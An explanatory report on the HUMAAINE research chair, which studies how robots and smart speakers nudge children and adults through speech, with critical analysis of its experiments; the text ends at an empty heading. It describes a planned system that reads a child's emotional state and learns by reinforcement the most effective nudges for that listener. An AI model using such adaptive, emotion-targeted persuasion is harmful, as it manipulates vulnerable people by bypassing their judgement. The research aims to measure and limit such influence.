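# The HUMAAINE research chair on emotion, influence and ethics in spoken dialogue with machines

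## What is the HUMAAINE chair, and who works in it?

HUMAAINE (Human-Machine Affective Interaction and Ethics) is a French research chair that studies how talking machines influence the people who talk with them. A "chair" here is a fixed-term research programme built around one scientist. HUMAAINE's researchers ask whether a robot or a smart speaker can steer someone's choices through speech, how well software can recognise emotion in a voice, and how to measure and limit such influence. The French national research agency, ANR, selected the programme in a 2019 call for chairs in artificial intelligence. ANR's project page, *HUman-MAchine Affective INteraction & Ethics*, lists a grant of 595,084 euros for 48 months from August 2020, which the chair's researchers cite as ANR-19-CHIA-0019. The grant averages a little under 150,000 euros a year, which makes this a small operation by the standards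 of AI research.

The scientist is Laurence Devillers, a professor at Sorbonne University who does her research at LISN, the Paris-Saclay computer science laboratory that was still called LIMSI when she applied for the grant. According to Sorbonne University's profile *Laurence Devillers*, her 1992 thesis on speech recognition combined neural networks with older statistical models. She turned to emotion in the voice in 2000, and in 2016 to the ethics of what machines do with the emotions they detect. The chair's name differs by one letter from HUMAINE, an older European network for emotion research. She also took part in that network, according to CNRS Le Journal's *Laurence Devillers*.

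### Nudges, sludge and manipulation

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the word "nudge" with their 2008 book of that name. They define a nudge as a feature of how someone presents a choice that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing the economic incentives. It must also be easy and cheap to avoid. Putting the fruit at eye level and the cake on a low shelf in a canteen is a nudge, but taking the cake off the menu or doubling its price is not.

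In 2020, Sunstein added that a nudge makes an action easier. Kalashnikova, Vasilescu and Devillers (2024) kept the older definition in *Linguistic Nudges and Verbal Interaction with Robots, Smart-Speakers, and Humans*. It suits their purposes better because it covers messages that discourage a habit as well as those that encourage one. Sludge is friction that makes a decision harder. For example, a gym creates sludge if it signs up members online in a minute but accepts cancellations only by registered letter.

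Manipulation is harder to separate from nudging. Philosophers mostly use "manipulation" for influence that bypasses a person's judgement, often by deceiving them or hiding the intention. The 2008 definition of a nudge rules out neither, so a nudge can be open or covert, and the information in it true or false. Kalashnikova and colleagues drew their techniques from a review that sorts 23 ways of nudging into six groups, one of which is called "Deceive". Devillers's summary for ANR uses the phrase "audio and spoken language manipulations (nudges)", as if the two words were interchangeable. In the chair's work, then, "nudge" is best read as the name of a technique, which leaves open whether a given nudge is acceptable.

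A linguistic nudge works through wording. For instance, a speaker mentions that responsible citizens take the train, and then asks how you plan to travel. Kalashnikova and colleagues point out that earlier research had mostly looked at such nudges in writing. A device that speaks addresses one person and can, in principle, adjust to the reply, unlike a canteen shelf, which is the same for everybody. Calboli (2022) argues that a robot could choose how openly to nudge each user and then monitor which mixture of nudge and openness works best. Devillers, who has a related worry about emotion, told Sorbonne University that profiling people by their feelings and behaviour also makes it possible to influence them. She sees a "strong manipulative power" in objects that use your first name and claim to love you.

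None of this shows whether people follow a machine more readily than a person. They may treat a friendly voice as a companion and lower their guard, or they may discount advice because it comes from a machine. Kalashnikova and colleagues cite earlier research in which people trusted humans more than machines. Only experiments can show which reaction is stronger in a given setting.

### The programme

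Devillers wrote the project summary on ANR's site herself, and the agency takes no responsibility for its contents, so it is best read as what the applicants planned and believed in 2019. The summary describes three strands.

One of the chair's subjects is the detection of social emotions in the human voice. This is part of affective computing, the study of machines that recognise, simulate or respond to human emotion. For this work, the chair mainly uses a collection of real calls to a French emergency medical service. In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) envisage the call handler's screen showing an estimate of the caller's emotional state during the call, to help the handler decide what to do.

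Emotion detection is also relevant to the study of influence. Kalashnikova and colleagues labelled the emotions in their recordings of adults with a scheme adapted from Devillers's 2005 call-centre research. They propose to test whether an emotion classifier's output correlates with a speaker's propensity to be influenced. If it does, auditors could use such software to identify people at risk, but companies could also use it to choose their targets.

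The chair is distinctive for its study of spoken nudges. Its researchers use Wizard-of-Oz experiments, in which participants believe a machine is acting by itself while researchers operate it. The method allows a fair comparison between speakers because a robot, a smart speaker and a human can all deliver the same script, so any difference in listeners' responses must come from something other than the words. However, in the experiment with adults, the devices could not answer participants' questions, and Kalashnikova and colleagues think this disappointed people and worsened their mood. This design measures how a voice and a body affect the way people receive a fixed text. An assistant that composes its own replies and pursues a line of argument would be a different test, and possibly a harder one for the listener.

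The remaining strand is evaluation. Devillers proposed to audit and measure how affective systems influence people, and to work towards systems that are "ethical by design", meaning that developers build in safeguards from the start. She acknowledged that the opacity of current AI systems is an obstacle. Outsiders who cannot see how a product chooses its words can still observe how those words affect listeners, which is one reason to run experiments. RITM, the economics and management laboratory at Paris-Saclay whose researchers work with the chair, also says that its vocal experiments with more and less vulnerable groups are meant to develop "nudge evaluation tools". The applicants mainly had elderly people and young children in mind, and they named care, education and transport as settings.

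This is also the vaguest part of the plan, since the summary contains no candidate measure and no threshold at which influence would become excessive. The plan does include teaching through master's courses and workshops, and explaining the technology to the public, on the grounds that people naturally tend to see human qualities in machines. Devillers told her university that she wants to lay foundations for good practice and is "not looking to regulate", though she has since convened a European standards group on nudging by AI.

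### From "Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?" to the chair

Devillers's team at LIMSI, which worked on the affective and social side of spoken interaction, began working with the Digital Economy team at RITM before the grant, in a project called "Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?". In a statement published by RITM, the two teams said they were collaborating because conversational agents such as Google Home could become a means of influencing individuals and were at that time "neither regulated nor evaluated and very obscure".

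The speech researchers knew how to record, transcribe and label conversation, while the economists came from a discipline that tests choices under controlled conditions and that had produced the idea of the nudge. Three of the economists, Fabrice Le Guel, Théo Marquis and Serge Pajak, presented their own paper on children and voice assistants at a 2020 conference on field experiments. Its title also began with "Bad nudge".

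The application to ANR relied on a trial that the team had run in an elementary school in June 2019. Devillers reported in the summary that a machine, either Google Home or the humanoid robot Pepper, had been "more efficient at nudging than adults". That is a strong claim to base on what she herself called a pre-experiment, and the chair's later recordings with adults do not support it. Kalashnikova, Pajak and colleagues (2022), in *Corpus Design for Studying Linguistic Nudges in Human-Computer Spoken Interactions*, judged from a pilot that a machine can influence people as much as a human can, and by 2024 the human partner was more influential than either device.

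### Who does what

RITM lists the senior investigators by laboratory. Ioana Vasilescu and Gilles Adda work with Devillers on speech and language at what was then LIMSI. Le Guel, Pajak and Marquis are the RITM investigators. Marquis was not part of the earlier project "Bad Nudge-Bad Robot?", and Grazia Cecere, one of the economists in that project, is not on the chair's list.

The team also has a partner from outside the sciences, Gemma Serrano, who co-authored the 2022 paper on adults. She is a professor of theology and co-directs the department of "digital humanism" at the Collège des Bernardins, a Catholic centre for study and culture in Paris. A conference notice from the Institut Catholique de Paris, *L'humanité en milieu numérique*, describes her field as the relations between technology, the body, feeling and forms of life. Volunteers from the Collège helped with the recordings of adults.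 Its researchers also carried out a study with the chair, which was the occasion for a public conference. LISN's *Nudge and conversational agents* announced speakers from social robotics, linguistics, behavioural economics, philosophy and theology.

Three doctoral researchers did much of the daily work, some more closely tied to the grant than others. Théo Deschamps-Berger, who worked on emotion recognition, has the clearest tie. His curriculum vitae lists the chair as the funder of his doctorate from October 2020 to September 2024, with Devillers and the speech scientist Lori Lamel as supervisors. The acknowledgements in his 2021 paper and in *Multiscale Contextual Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition in Emergency Call Center Conversations* (2023) match this. His thesis, *Social Emotion Recognition with multimodal deep learning architecture in emergency call centers* (2024), belongs to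 the first strand.

Natalia Kalashnikova led the recordings with adults and then wrote a thesis, *Towards detection of nudges in Human-Human and Human-Machine interactions* (2024). In their 2024 paper, she and her co-authors thank the chair for supporting the research and cite the grant number. This acknowledgement links the experiment to the chair but does not show who paid for her doctorate.

Hugues Ali Mehenni's connection to the chair is looser. He was first author of the paper on the school experiment, *Nudges with conversational agents and social robots* (2020), and his co-authors included Kobylyanskaya, Vasilescu and Devillers. His thesis, *Nudges in human-machine interaction* (2023), is about an agent that can adapt its nudges to the individual, which is close to the danger that Calboli and Devillers describe. LISN's entry for the thesis has no funding statement, so the evidence linking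 him to the chair is his subject and his co-authors.

### Money and goodwill

The chair's public descriptions give an amount for only one backer, ANR, at 595,084 euros. The other backers appear in two overlapping lists. In the ANR summary, Devillers lists the supporters as LIMSI itself, the Cognition Institute, the engineering school ENSC in Bordeaux and The Future of Society, a think tank. She also names the first outside bodies to join as the Domicile foundation, the Collège des Bernardins and IRCEM, an insurance and pensions group for domestic workers, followed by Renault, a company she spells CareCever, and the MAIF and Anne de Gaulle foundations.

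RITM's list is slightly different. It puts the Domicile and Anne de Gaulle foundations first, omits IRCEM and ENSC, and places MAIF among the industrial partners. It also specifies that the industrial partners came in "with support letters". Such letters show interest and help an application, but they need not commit the signatory to pay anything. Neither list makes clear whether the foundations gave money. Both also mention cooperation with Osaka University, the German AI research centre DFKI and partners in Canada, which the team was still "building" in the ANR summary.

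According to the 2023 paper, the emotion research received in-kind support through computing time on national machines and an agreement with the Paris public hospitals, and the older HUMAINE network paid part of the cost of labelling the data. RITM lists DATAIA, the AI institute at Paris-Saclay, among the chair's supporters, while a biography of Devillers from CCNE, the French national ethics committee, describes the chair as belonging to DATAIA.

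### Since August 2024

The grant was set to run for 48 months from August 2020, so it nominally ended in August 2024. The doctoral work finished at about the same time. Kalashnikova and Deschamps-Berger both have theses dated 2024, and Deschamps-Berger left for a company that makes customer-service software. The chair's title remained in use after the funding period. Polytechnique Insights' *Laurence Devillers*, a profile recent enough to include a book and a state honour from 2026, describes her in the present tense as head of the chair, as does an undated profile from the Domus Artist Residency. Neither mentions a renewal, an extension or new funding. In May 2026, ANR's project page still gave the original duration and the summary from the application, with no account of results. The chair therefore survives at least as a name for Devillers's line of research at LISN, but it is uncertain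 whether it still has dedicated funding.

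## Do children follow a machine more readily than an adult?

The chair's evidence on children comes from one private primary school in France, where 91 pupils aged 5 to 10 each talked for about eight minutes with a Pepper robot, a Google Home speaker or an adult. The trial took place in June 2019 according to Devillers's application to ANR, but in early July according to the full paper, in D'Haro, Callejas and Nakamura's *Conversational Dialogue Systems for the Next Decade*. Ali Mehenni and colleagues concluded that the two machines were "more influential in nudging children than the human interlocutor". Their figures support this for the second of the two nudges they tried, but only partly for the first.

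### The marble game

The researchers split the children into three groups with similar mixes of age and gender. Pepper talked with 29 children, the speaker with 31, and the adult, a doctoral student, with 31. The dialogue followed a script, and the team ran both machines using the Wizard-of-Oz method.

Each session began with a children's version of the dictator game, which economists use to measure altruism. In the usual game, one player receives some money and decides alone how much to give to another. The children had marbles instead of money and could give some to an unnamed classmate. On average they gave away about 45 per cent, or 4.6 marbles, which implies that each child had about ten.

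After the child's first choice, the partner nudged the child and asked again, then tried a different nudge and asked a third time. Both nudges relied on anchoring, people's tendency to give answers closer to a number they have just heard. One referred to what other children did, and the other was in the first person. Ali Mehenni and colleagues do not print the wording or the numbers, but remarks such as "most children gave seven" and "I would give seven" would fit their description.

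They then measured how much closer each child had moved to the suggested number:

nudge score = |choice before − suggested number| − |choice after − suggested number|

Suppose a child first gives four marbles, hears the number eight and then gives six. The gap between the child's number and the one they heard has shrunk from four to two, so the score is 2. The normalised score is this figure divided by the original gap, which is 0.5 for this child and 1 for a child who complies fully. The table shows normalised scores in brackets.

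| Partner | Children | Changed after first nudge | Changed after second nudge | Mean score, first nudge | Mean score, second nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 31 | 15 (48%) | 7 (23%) | 0.68 (0.12) | 0.97 (0.19) |
| Robot | 29 | 12 (41%) | 17 (59%) | 1.10 (0.30) | 1.90 (0.43) |
| Speaker | 31 | 19 (61%) | 19 (61%) | 1.26 (0.26) | 1.48 (0.46) |

At the first nudge, the adult got more children to change their choice than the robot did, but the children who changed with the robot changed by more on average. Ali Mehenni and colleagues write that the machines had more influence both times, which is true only if influence is measured by the average score. At the second nudge, the machines had much more influence on either measure, and 36 of the 60 children with a machine changed their choice, compared with 7 of the 31 with the adult.

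The paper contains no significance tests. A chi-squared test on the published counts, with the two machines pooled, gives a p-value above 0.7 for the first nudge and about 0.001 for the second. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the second gap, even allowing for the comparison having been chosen after the results were known. The scores in marbles are less reliable. If the adult's second score came only from the seven children who changed their choice, they moved by about four marbles each, and one or two more such children would have raised the average noticeably.

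The children's average gift changed little with the nudges, going from 4.58 marbles to 4.70 and then to 4.43. Some children must therefore have given more while others gave fewer.

### One adult in one school

The doctoral student was the only adult in the comparison. They belonged to the project and knew about the experiment, though their own research was on another topic. If they delivered the second nudge stiffly, adults in general would appear less influential in the data. Several adults who did not know what the team hoped to find would have made a much better comparison.

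There was also no control group that answered the same question three times without a nudge. Some children probably change their answer when asked again because the repetition suggests that the first answer was wrong. A child might also suspect that a machine had misheard. The nudge score partly accounts for these effects, since it counts movement towards the suggested number, but the counts of children who changed their choice do not account for them at all.

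The effect of novelty is harder to judge. A talking robot is unusual at school, and eight minutes is too short to show whether its influence would fade as children got used to it or grow as they became attached to it. The hidden operator also matters, because a person who understands the child can keep a conversation going where a 2019 product would have had trouble. The experiment measured how children respond to what they take to be a capable machine. That is reasonable to study, but it doesn't show what a Google Home could have done by itself.

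In the economists' companion paper, *Bad Nudge, Kids and Voice Assistants*, Marquis, Le Guel and Pajak (2021) studied how feasible it is for voice devices to manipulate children. They analysed an experiment with a smart speaker and a robot in a French primary school in July 2019, so they almost certainly used the same sessions rather than data from a second school. Kalashnikova and colleagues later cited the two papers together as showing that machines can influence children's choices. That claim is weaker, but better supported, than the claim that machines influence children more effectively than adults do.

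Pilli and Nallur (2025), in *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, read more into the result and take it to suggest "authority bias and social influence bias". Authority is an odd explanation when the adult influenced the children least, unless the children thought that a machine knew more than a person. The marble game did not test whether they thought so.

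### Robots as peers

A better-known experiment from the year before had also found that children give way to robots. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s conformity test. The participant sees a line and says aloud which of three others has the same length, after the rest of the group has answered. In 12 of 18 rounds, the rest of the group all give the same wrong answer.

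Sixty adults did this either alone, with three human accomplices, or with three small humanoid robots. The human group made them significantly less accurate in the rigged rounds, while the robots had no detectable effect. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, either alone or with the robots. The children with robots made more mistakes in the rigged rounds (p = 0.002) but not in the others, and 74 per cent of their wrong answers in the rigged rounds matched the robots' answer, so general distraction is an unlikely cause. The adults' results fit the chair's later recordings of adults, in which the human partner had the most influence.

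Justine Cassell, a human-computer interaction researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected to the study's design in TNW's *Scientists just 'proved' that it's easier to influence children with robots* (2018). She noted that the children never faced a human group, so they may follow robots less than they follow other children, or they may follow everybody. She added that the robot, a Nao, looks and sounds like a child, so the adults who ignored it may have been treating it as a child rather than a machine. Vollmer and colleagues had acknowledged the missing human group as a limitation, explaining that it is difficult to get children to act as convincing accomplices.

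The school experiment partly addresses Cassell's criticism because it included a human partner, but her point about age also applies. Pepper is 120 centimetres tall and child-like in appearance, according to SWPS University, so the children who met it were comparing themselves with something more like a playmate than the doctoral student was. Including a child who read the same script would have helped separate the effect of being a machine from the effect of seeming young.

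Tony Belpaeme, one of Vollmer's co-authors, told Euronews (2018) that children probably yielded because the robots were "quite small and cute", with large eyes, and because children readily suspend disbelief and see a robot as a character. The Google Home smart speaker has no eyes or face, yet it changed the choices of 19 out of 31 children both times. Cuteness therefore can't fully explain the effect, though a voice alone may be enough for a child to imagine a character. Vollmer and colleagues also suggest that the children may have been deferring to the adult experimenter who had brought the robots. This could apply equally to a speaker that researchers set up in a classroom.

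More recent research suggests that the answer depends on the kind of influence. In *Preschoolers attribute preferences in response to human but not robot gaze*, Manzi et al. (2026) showed 58 Italian children aged 3 to 5 videos of a human and a robot looking at things. The children inferred what the human liked from where the human looked, but did not do the same for the robot. They were younger than most of the pupils in the marble game, and they watched a silent cue on a screen instead of talking to a machine in the room. Even so, the result counts against any general rule that young children respond more to robots. Konrad Maj and colleagues at SWPS University studied how children learn from Pepper when its communication style varies. A polite robot and a commanding one may well differ in influence, and the school experiment did not compare the two.

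### Listening for the child's state of mind

The children spoke little during the marble game. The rest of the session consisted of an open question, meant to test how much the child trusted the partner, and a quiz about video games. The partner sometimes repeated a quiz question several turns later, to measure attention and to find out which strategies might raise a child's trust in a robot, and potentially affection for it. Ali Mehenni and colleagues report no results on trust or affection. They used the roughly twelve hours of recordings to study what they call the "user state".

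Annotators labelled stretches of speech for emotion, interest, doubt and understanding. They also marked laughter, hesitation and whether the child spoke politely or colloquially. Two annotators labelled 15 recordings independently so the team could check their agreement. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.76 for emotion and 0.68 for doubt. These are good scores, but the team calculated them only on the 134 stretches, out of 412, that both annotators had labelled. In the other two-thirds, one annotator applied a label and the other did not.

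The team then trained software to predict the labels from 1,581 acoustic measurements of each stretch, without using the words. They scored it by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier. The better of the two methods they tried for most of the labels, a support vector machine, scored:

- 0.82 for polite against colloquial speech;
- 0.71 for telling hesitation, laughter and other speech apart;
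- 0.65 for understanding against confusion;
- 0.59 for doubt, confidence or neither;
- 0.56 for positive emotion, negative emotion or neither, and the same for interest.

Guessing among three equally common classes would score about 0.33, so the software did better than guessing. It was weakest on emotion and interest, which a persuader would particularly want to know about. It had only 59 examples of negative emotion and 49 of disinterest to learn from. The paper does not state whether the team kept each child's recordings out of the training data when testing on that child. If they did not, the scores may be higher because the software had been trained on the same voices.

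This work aimed to build a machine that adapts its nudges. In the planned system, the software estimates the child's state from each new utterance and passes the probabilities to a dialogue manager, the component that selects what to say next. The dialogue manager learns by reinforcement, trying different strategies and coming to favour those that succeed. Its stated goal is to "learn the most efficient nudging strategies" for the person it is talking to. Ali Mehenni pursued this in his 2023 thesis.

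This is very close to the product that the chair warns about. The team defends it in the 2020 paper by saying that they want to measure how strongly such machines influence people, make the public aware of possible misuse and open an ethical debate. This defence works well for the marble game, because the stakes were tiny, the university's ethics committee had approved the protocol, and the researchers explained to the children afterwards how the robot worked.

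The justification is less convincing for the adaptive system. Regulators need some idea of what a machine that learns each listener's weak points could achieve, and companies may not tell them, so there is a case for building one in a public laboratory. But the work also shows others how to build one, and Ali Mehenni and colleagues propose no limits on whom the system may nudge or towards what. Kalashnikova and colleagues suggested a possible limit in their 2022 paper. A nudge that prompts reflection may help people decide for themselves, whereas one aimed at automatic responses "would be considered only manipulative". Anchoring works mostly on automatic responses, so by that standard the children in the marble game were already being manipulated.

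## Can a talking machine change adults' opinions?

In the chair's pilot with adults, machines influenced opinions about as much as a human did, but in its larger study the human had more influence. Neither result is secure, because neither analysis compares the human and the machines directly. The larger study has better evidence that adults became less willing to adopt some green habits after hearing arguments against those habits.

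### The pilot

Kalashnikova and colleagues ran the pilot over two days in December 2021 with 49 visitors to the Collège des Bernardins. Each person talked for about 15 minutes with a Pepper robot, a Google Home speaker or a woman from the research team. The conversation covered five ecological habits: making your own cleaning products, using tote bags, driving an electric car, taking the train instead of the plane, and replacing some meat. The partner asked how willing the person was to adopt each habit, on a scale from 1 to 5. After some distracting questions, such as how often they changed their phone, the partner gave a nudge on each habit and asked for the rating again. Three of the six groups heard nudges in favour of three habits and against the other two, and the remaining groups heard the reverse.

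The researchers subtracted each person's first rating from the second. They compared the partners by the standard deviation of these changes, reasoning that a higher value meant more people had changed their minds. They could not use the average change because each partner had encouraged some people and discouraged others, so rises and falls would cancel out. The standard deviation was highest for the human on three habits, for the robot on tote bags and for the speaker on electric cars.

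But a standard deviation measures how much the changes differ from one another, not how far the nudge influenced people. If a nudge raised everybody's rating by exactly one point, it would have worked perfectly, yet the standard deviation would be zero. If half the group went up a point and the other half went down a point because they answered carelessly, the standard deviation would be about 1. In the pilot, the highest standard deviation for any combination of partner and nudge was 1.89, when the robot argued against tote bags, yet the average rating for tote bags rose by 0.29. When the human argued against home-made cleaning products, the standard deviation was 1.52 and the average rating rose by a full point.

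A better measure would count changes in the direction of the nudge as positive and changes against it as negative, much as the nudge score did in the children's marble game. Even then, groups of about eight people would have given very imprecise results. Kalashnikova and colleagues described their findings as tendencies. The pilot is most useful as preparation for the larger study.

### Seven habits and a written survey

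For the 2024 paper, Kalashnikova and colleagues recruited 98 native French speakers. They added electric scooters and French-grown green beans to the list of habits, and participants now gave their first ratings in a written survey before the conversation.

The 2024 paper does not make clear whether its 98 participants include the pilot's 49. Kalashnikova, Hutin and colleagues (2023), in *Effet de l'anthropomorphisme des machines sur le français adressé aux robots*, analysed 71 speakers recorded in April and June 2022, and the 2024 paper presents this research as a use of its own corpus. If the 98 include those 71 speakers, at most 27 can come from the pilot. The pilot's participants had also given their first ratings aloud and had never rated scooters or green beans, so the larger study probably consists mostly or entirely of new people.

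The conversation began with small talk and hypothetical choices, such as whether to spend 100 euros on groceries at a supermarket or pay more at a local market. For each of the seven habits, the partner then gave a nudge and asked the survey question again, with quiz questions mixed in to disguise the purpose. More hypothetical choices followed, such as whether to leave glass bottles beside the rubbish bins or walk to the distant glass bin. Each participant heard either encouraging or discouraging nudges, which the researchers call nudges with positive and negative influence.

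Suppose a participant wrote 4 for their willingness to buy an electric car. In the positive version, the partner tells them that an electric car is a good way to live without fossil fuels and costs at least 25 per cent less to maintain. In the negative version, the partner says that making an electric car pollutes as much as making a petrol car, and that the batteries need rare metals which are hard to recycle. The partner then asks for a rating from 1 to 5. If the participant answers 5 after the positive message, or 3 after the negative one, their spoken rating has moved one point in the intended direction.

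Both messages are short arguments, though the negative one covers making the car but not driving it. They give people a reason to change their minds, unlike a canteen that puts the fruit at eye level, so this part of the study is close to a test of ordinary persuasion. The messages about green beans appeal more to feeling. The positive one tells participants that they are already among "the most responsible citizens". The script was fixed, so people presumably received this compliment whatever they had answered. The negative one warns that pesticides used on French beans can harm the brain and lungs.

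### Which messages moved people

The researchers compared the written and spoken ratings with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other by more than would be likely by chance. The table gives the p-values, first by type of nudge and then by partner. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

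| Habit | Positive nudge | Negative nudge | Human | Smart speaker | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green beans | 0.14 | 0.0000065 | 0.005 | 0.34 | 0.0001 |
| Plant proteins | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.52 |
| Tote bags | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Cleaning products | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Electric car | 0.07 | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| Electric scooter | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.004 | 0.0005 | 0.07 |
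| Train | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

Ratings changed significantly for three habits after negative nudges and for two after positive ones. In the pilot, positive nudges had seemed stronger. Kalashnikova and colleagues attribute the new result to participants' high initial ratings, which left little room for positive nudges to raise them. They suspect that participants wanted to look like good citizens in the survey, and that hearing a respectable argument against a green habit made it acceptable to lower their rating.

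Running fourteen tests makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The paper does not apply the Bonferroni correction, which accounts for this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests. The correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0036. All five significant results would remain significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation for them.

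Something other than the nudges could have caused the changes, because the paper describes no group that answered twice without hearing a nudge. People wrote their first rating on a form and spoke the second to a partner, with two members of the research team in the room. Someone who started at 5 could only stay there or go down, so some ratings would probably have fallen even without a nudge.

The two types of nudge partly make up for the missing group, since everybody made the same switch from paper to speech. On green beans and electric cars, only the people who heard the negative message changed significantly, which suggests the message mattered. A direct test between the two halves of the sample would have been stronger evidence, but the paper does not include one. It also omits the average changes, so the size of the effect is unknown.

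The scooter result is odd because ratings probably moved the same way after the positive and negative messages. They changed significantly with both types of nudge, and with both the human and the speaker. The figures for each partner appear to combine the two messages, so opposite shifts would largely have cancelled out. The positive message was a joke about a scooter accident, which may have put people off, or people may rate scooters differently aloud than on paper.

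A smaller inconsistency affects the result for green beans, which had the study's lowest p-value. The survey question printed in the paper is about beans imported from abroad, but the printed nudges end with a question about beans grown in France. If the researchers had compared those answers without reversing one of the scales, the positive group should also have shown a large shift, and it did not. The mismatch is therefore more likely a slip in the paper than an error in the data.

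Kalashnikova and colleagues also asked whether appeals to emotion work better than appeals to reflection. By their classification, four of the eight emotional messages produced significant results, compared with one of the other six. Fourteen messages are too few to support a general rule. The paper also gives no results for the hypothetical choices, so it is unclear whether people who changed a rating would have chosen differently in the supermarket.

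### Did the human have more influence?

Participants' answers changed significantly on four habits with the human partner, two with the robot and two with the speaker. Kalashnikova and colleagues concluded, plausibly, that the human influenced more of the participants' answers. They suggest that people feel freer to discuss their opinions with a human, or find it easier to reject an idea when it comes from a device.

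However, counting significant results is a poor way to compare partners. On tote bags, the p-values were 0.04 for the human, 0.05 for the speaker and 0.07 for the robot. The evidence is almost the same for all three, yet the human and the speaker each get a point and the robot gets none. The speaker's point depends on how the researchers rounded its p-value, which is exactly at the threshold.

A Bonferroni correction for the 21 tests by partner reverses the ranking. It lowers the threshold to about 0.0024, which leaves one significant result for the robot, on green beans, and one for the speaker, on scooters. The human has none, since its lowest p-value is 0.004. The human's lead therefore depends heavily on the threshold, but the reversal does not mean that the machines were more influential, because the corrected count has the same flaw as the original one.

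Because the two types of nudge are combined, a partner who was very good at both encouraging and discouraging people could also show no significant results, as the rises and falls would offset each other. A partner who happened to have more participants in the negative half would do better. Kalashnikova and colleagues acknowledge that the groups were unbalanced by partner and gender and that they needed another recording session, but they do not give the full sample's group sizes. Among the 71 people recorded in 2022, the human had 21 participants, the speaker 22 and the robot 28. If the full sample was similar, the human reached significance with a smaller group, which counts slightly in the human's favour.

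The obvious analysis is to score each change by whether it followed the nudge, then test whether the average score differs between partners. The researchers have the data to do this. Until somebody does, the study gives no good reason to rank the human above the machines or to think they are equal.

### The emotion labels

The team made a labelled corpus from a subset of the recordings. They selected the 73 participants who had changed at least two ratings, or one rating by at least two points. The paper divides these into 51 who were "nudged" and 22 who were not, but later describes the 22 as people who did not change their ratings, which contradicts the selection rule. The 22 may have changed their ratings in the opposite direction to the nudge, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

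Three students labelled the participants' speech, two to each conversation. They listened in order and chose from 17 labels, such as irritation, doubt, amusement and confidence. They did not watch the available video because they thought seeing the person might bias them. Their agreement was fairly good, with a kappa of 0.66. More than half of the segments fell into the broad class of joy, which includes interest, as might be expected of volunteers who had answered a call about ecology and machines.

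According to the paper's table, the nudged group showed more interest while hearing the nudges (p = 0.01) and during the hypothetical choices afterwards (p = 0.003). The text gives 0.0002 for both, probably a copying error, since those values match another table's comparison between the human and the speaker. The nudged group also sounded less confident from the introduction until the nudges began (p-values between 0.004 and 0.025) and more embarrassed at the end (p = 0.04).

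Low confidence is the most useful of these signs because it came before the nudges, so it could in principle help predict who will change their minds. Interest is harder to interpret, since people may change their minds because a message interests them, or sound interested because it has just surprised them. All of these results are tentative. If the researchers tested 17 labels at five points in the conversation, they made 85 comparisons, of which about four would have p-values below 0.05 by chance, and the table contains six.

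The differences between partners are much clearer. People talking to the speaker sounded more irritated than those talking to the human once the nudges began, and less interested, with p-values well below 0.001. People were more interested in the robot than in the human at first, but then lost interest in it. In most parts of the conversation, the human amused them more than either device did. If the human did have more influence, it may simply be because the conversation was more enjoyable. A device that could answer questions and share a joke might close much of that gap.

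### How people talk to devices

The same recordings show that people speak differently to a machine. In the 2023 study of 71 people, participants talked for an average of 372 seconds with the human, 191 with the speaker and 147 with the robot, though only the difference between human and robot was significant. They also spoke faster to the human, at 2.96 words a second, than to the speaker (2.50) or the robot (2.63).

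People used significantly fewer filled pauses, such as the French "euh", with the speaker than with either the human or the robot. During small talk they used 0.35 a second with the human and 0.19 with the robot, but by the last part of the conversation these two rates were almost equal. Because the robot was closer to the human on this measure, Kalashnikova and colleagues' conclusion that people use one style of speech for all devices holds for speed and length but not for filled pauses.

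Whether people were talking to a human or a machine did not fully explain their pitch either. *Do We Speak to Robots Looking Like Humans* (Kalashnikova, Hutin and colleagues, 2023) studied pitch in the same setting. According to the 2024 paper's summary, women's average pitch followed the same course over the conversation with the speaker as with the human, whereas men's pitch with the speaker followed the pattern seen with the robot.

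Both devices used Pepper's synthetic voice, which the 2023 study of speech rate describes as a child's and the 2024 paper likens to a teenage girl's or a high-pitched woman's. The human partners were adults, so participants may have been adjusting to a young voice rather than to a machine, as the researchers acknowledge. Cassell's objection to the conformity experiment therefore also applies to the chair's results on influence. The researchers could easily have tested it by using a device with an adult voice.

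### Detecting a nudge

Kalashnikova based her 2024 thesis on these recordings, and the chair funded her doctorate, according to the acknowledgements in the French paper. In 2022, she and her colleagues described the aim of the thesis as building software that recognises nudges in speech by measuring alignment, the tendency of two speakers to become more alike in their words, voice and emotion as they talk.

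The thesis therefore moves the chair's work from measuring influence to detecting it, which would be more useful to an auditor. However, the recordings contain only a small set of scripted nudges, so a detector trained on the partner's words could learn to recognise those sentences and miss others. Signs in the listener's speech might work better for new messages, but they would show that someone is reacting, not necessarily that anyone is nudging them. A convincing test would use new nudges on new topics, and ordinary conversation to measure how often the detector raises a false alarm.

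### Machines that can argue back

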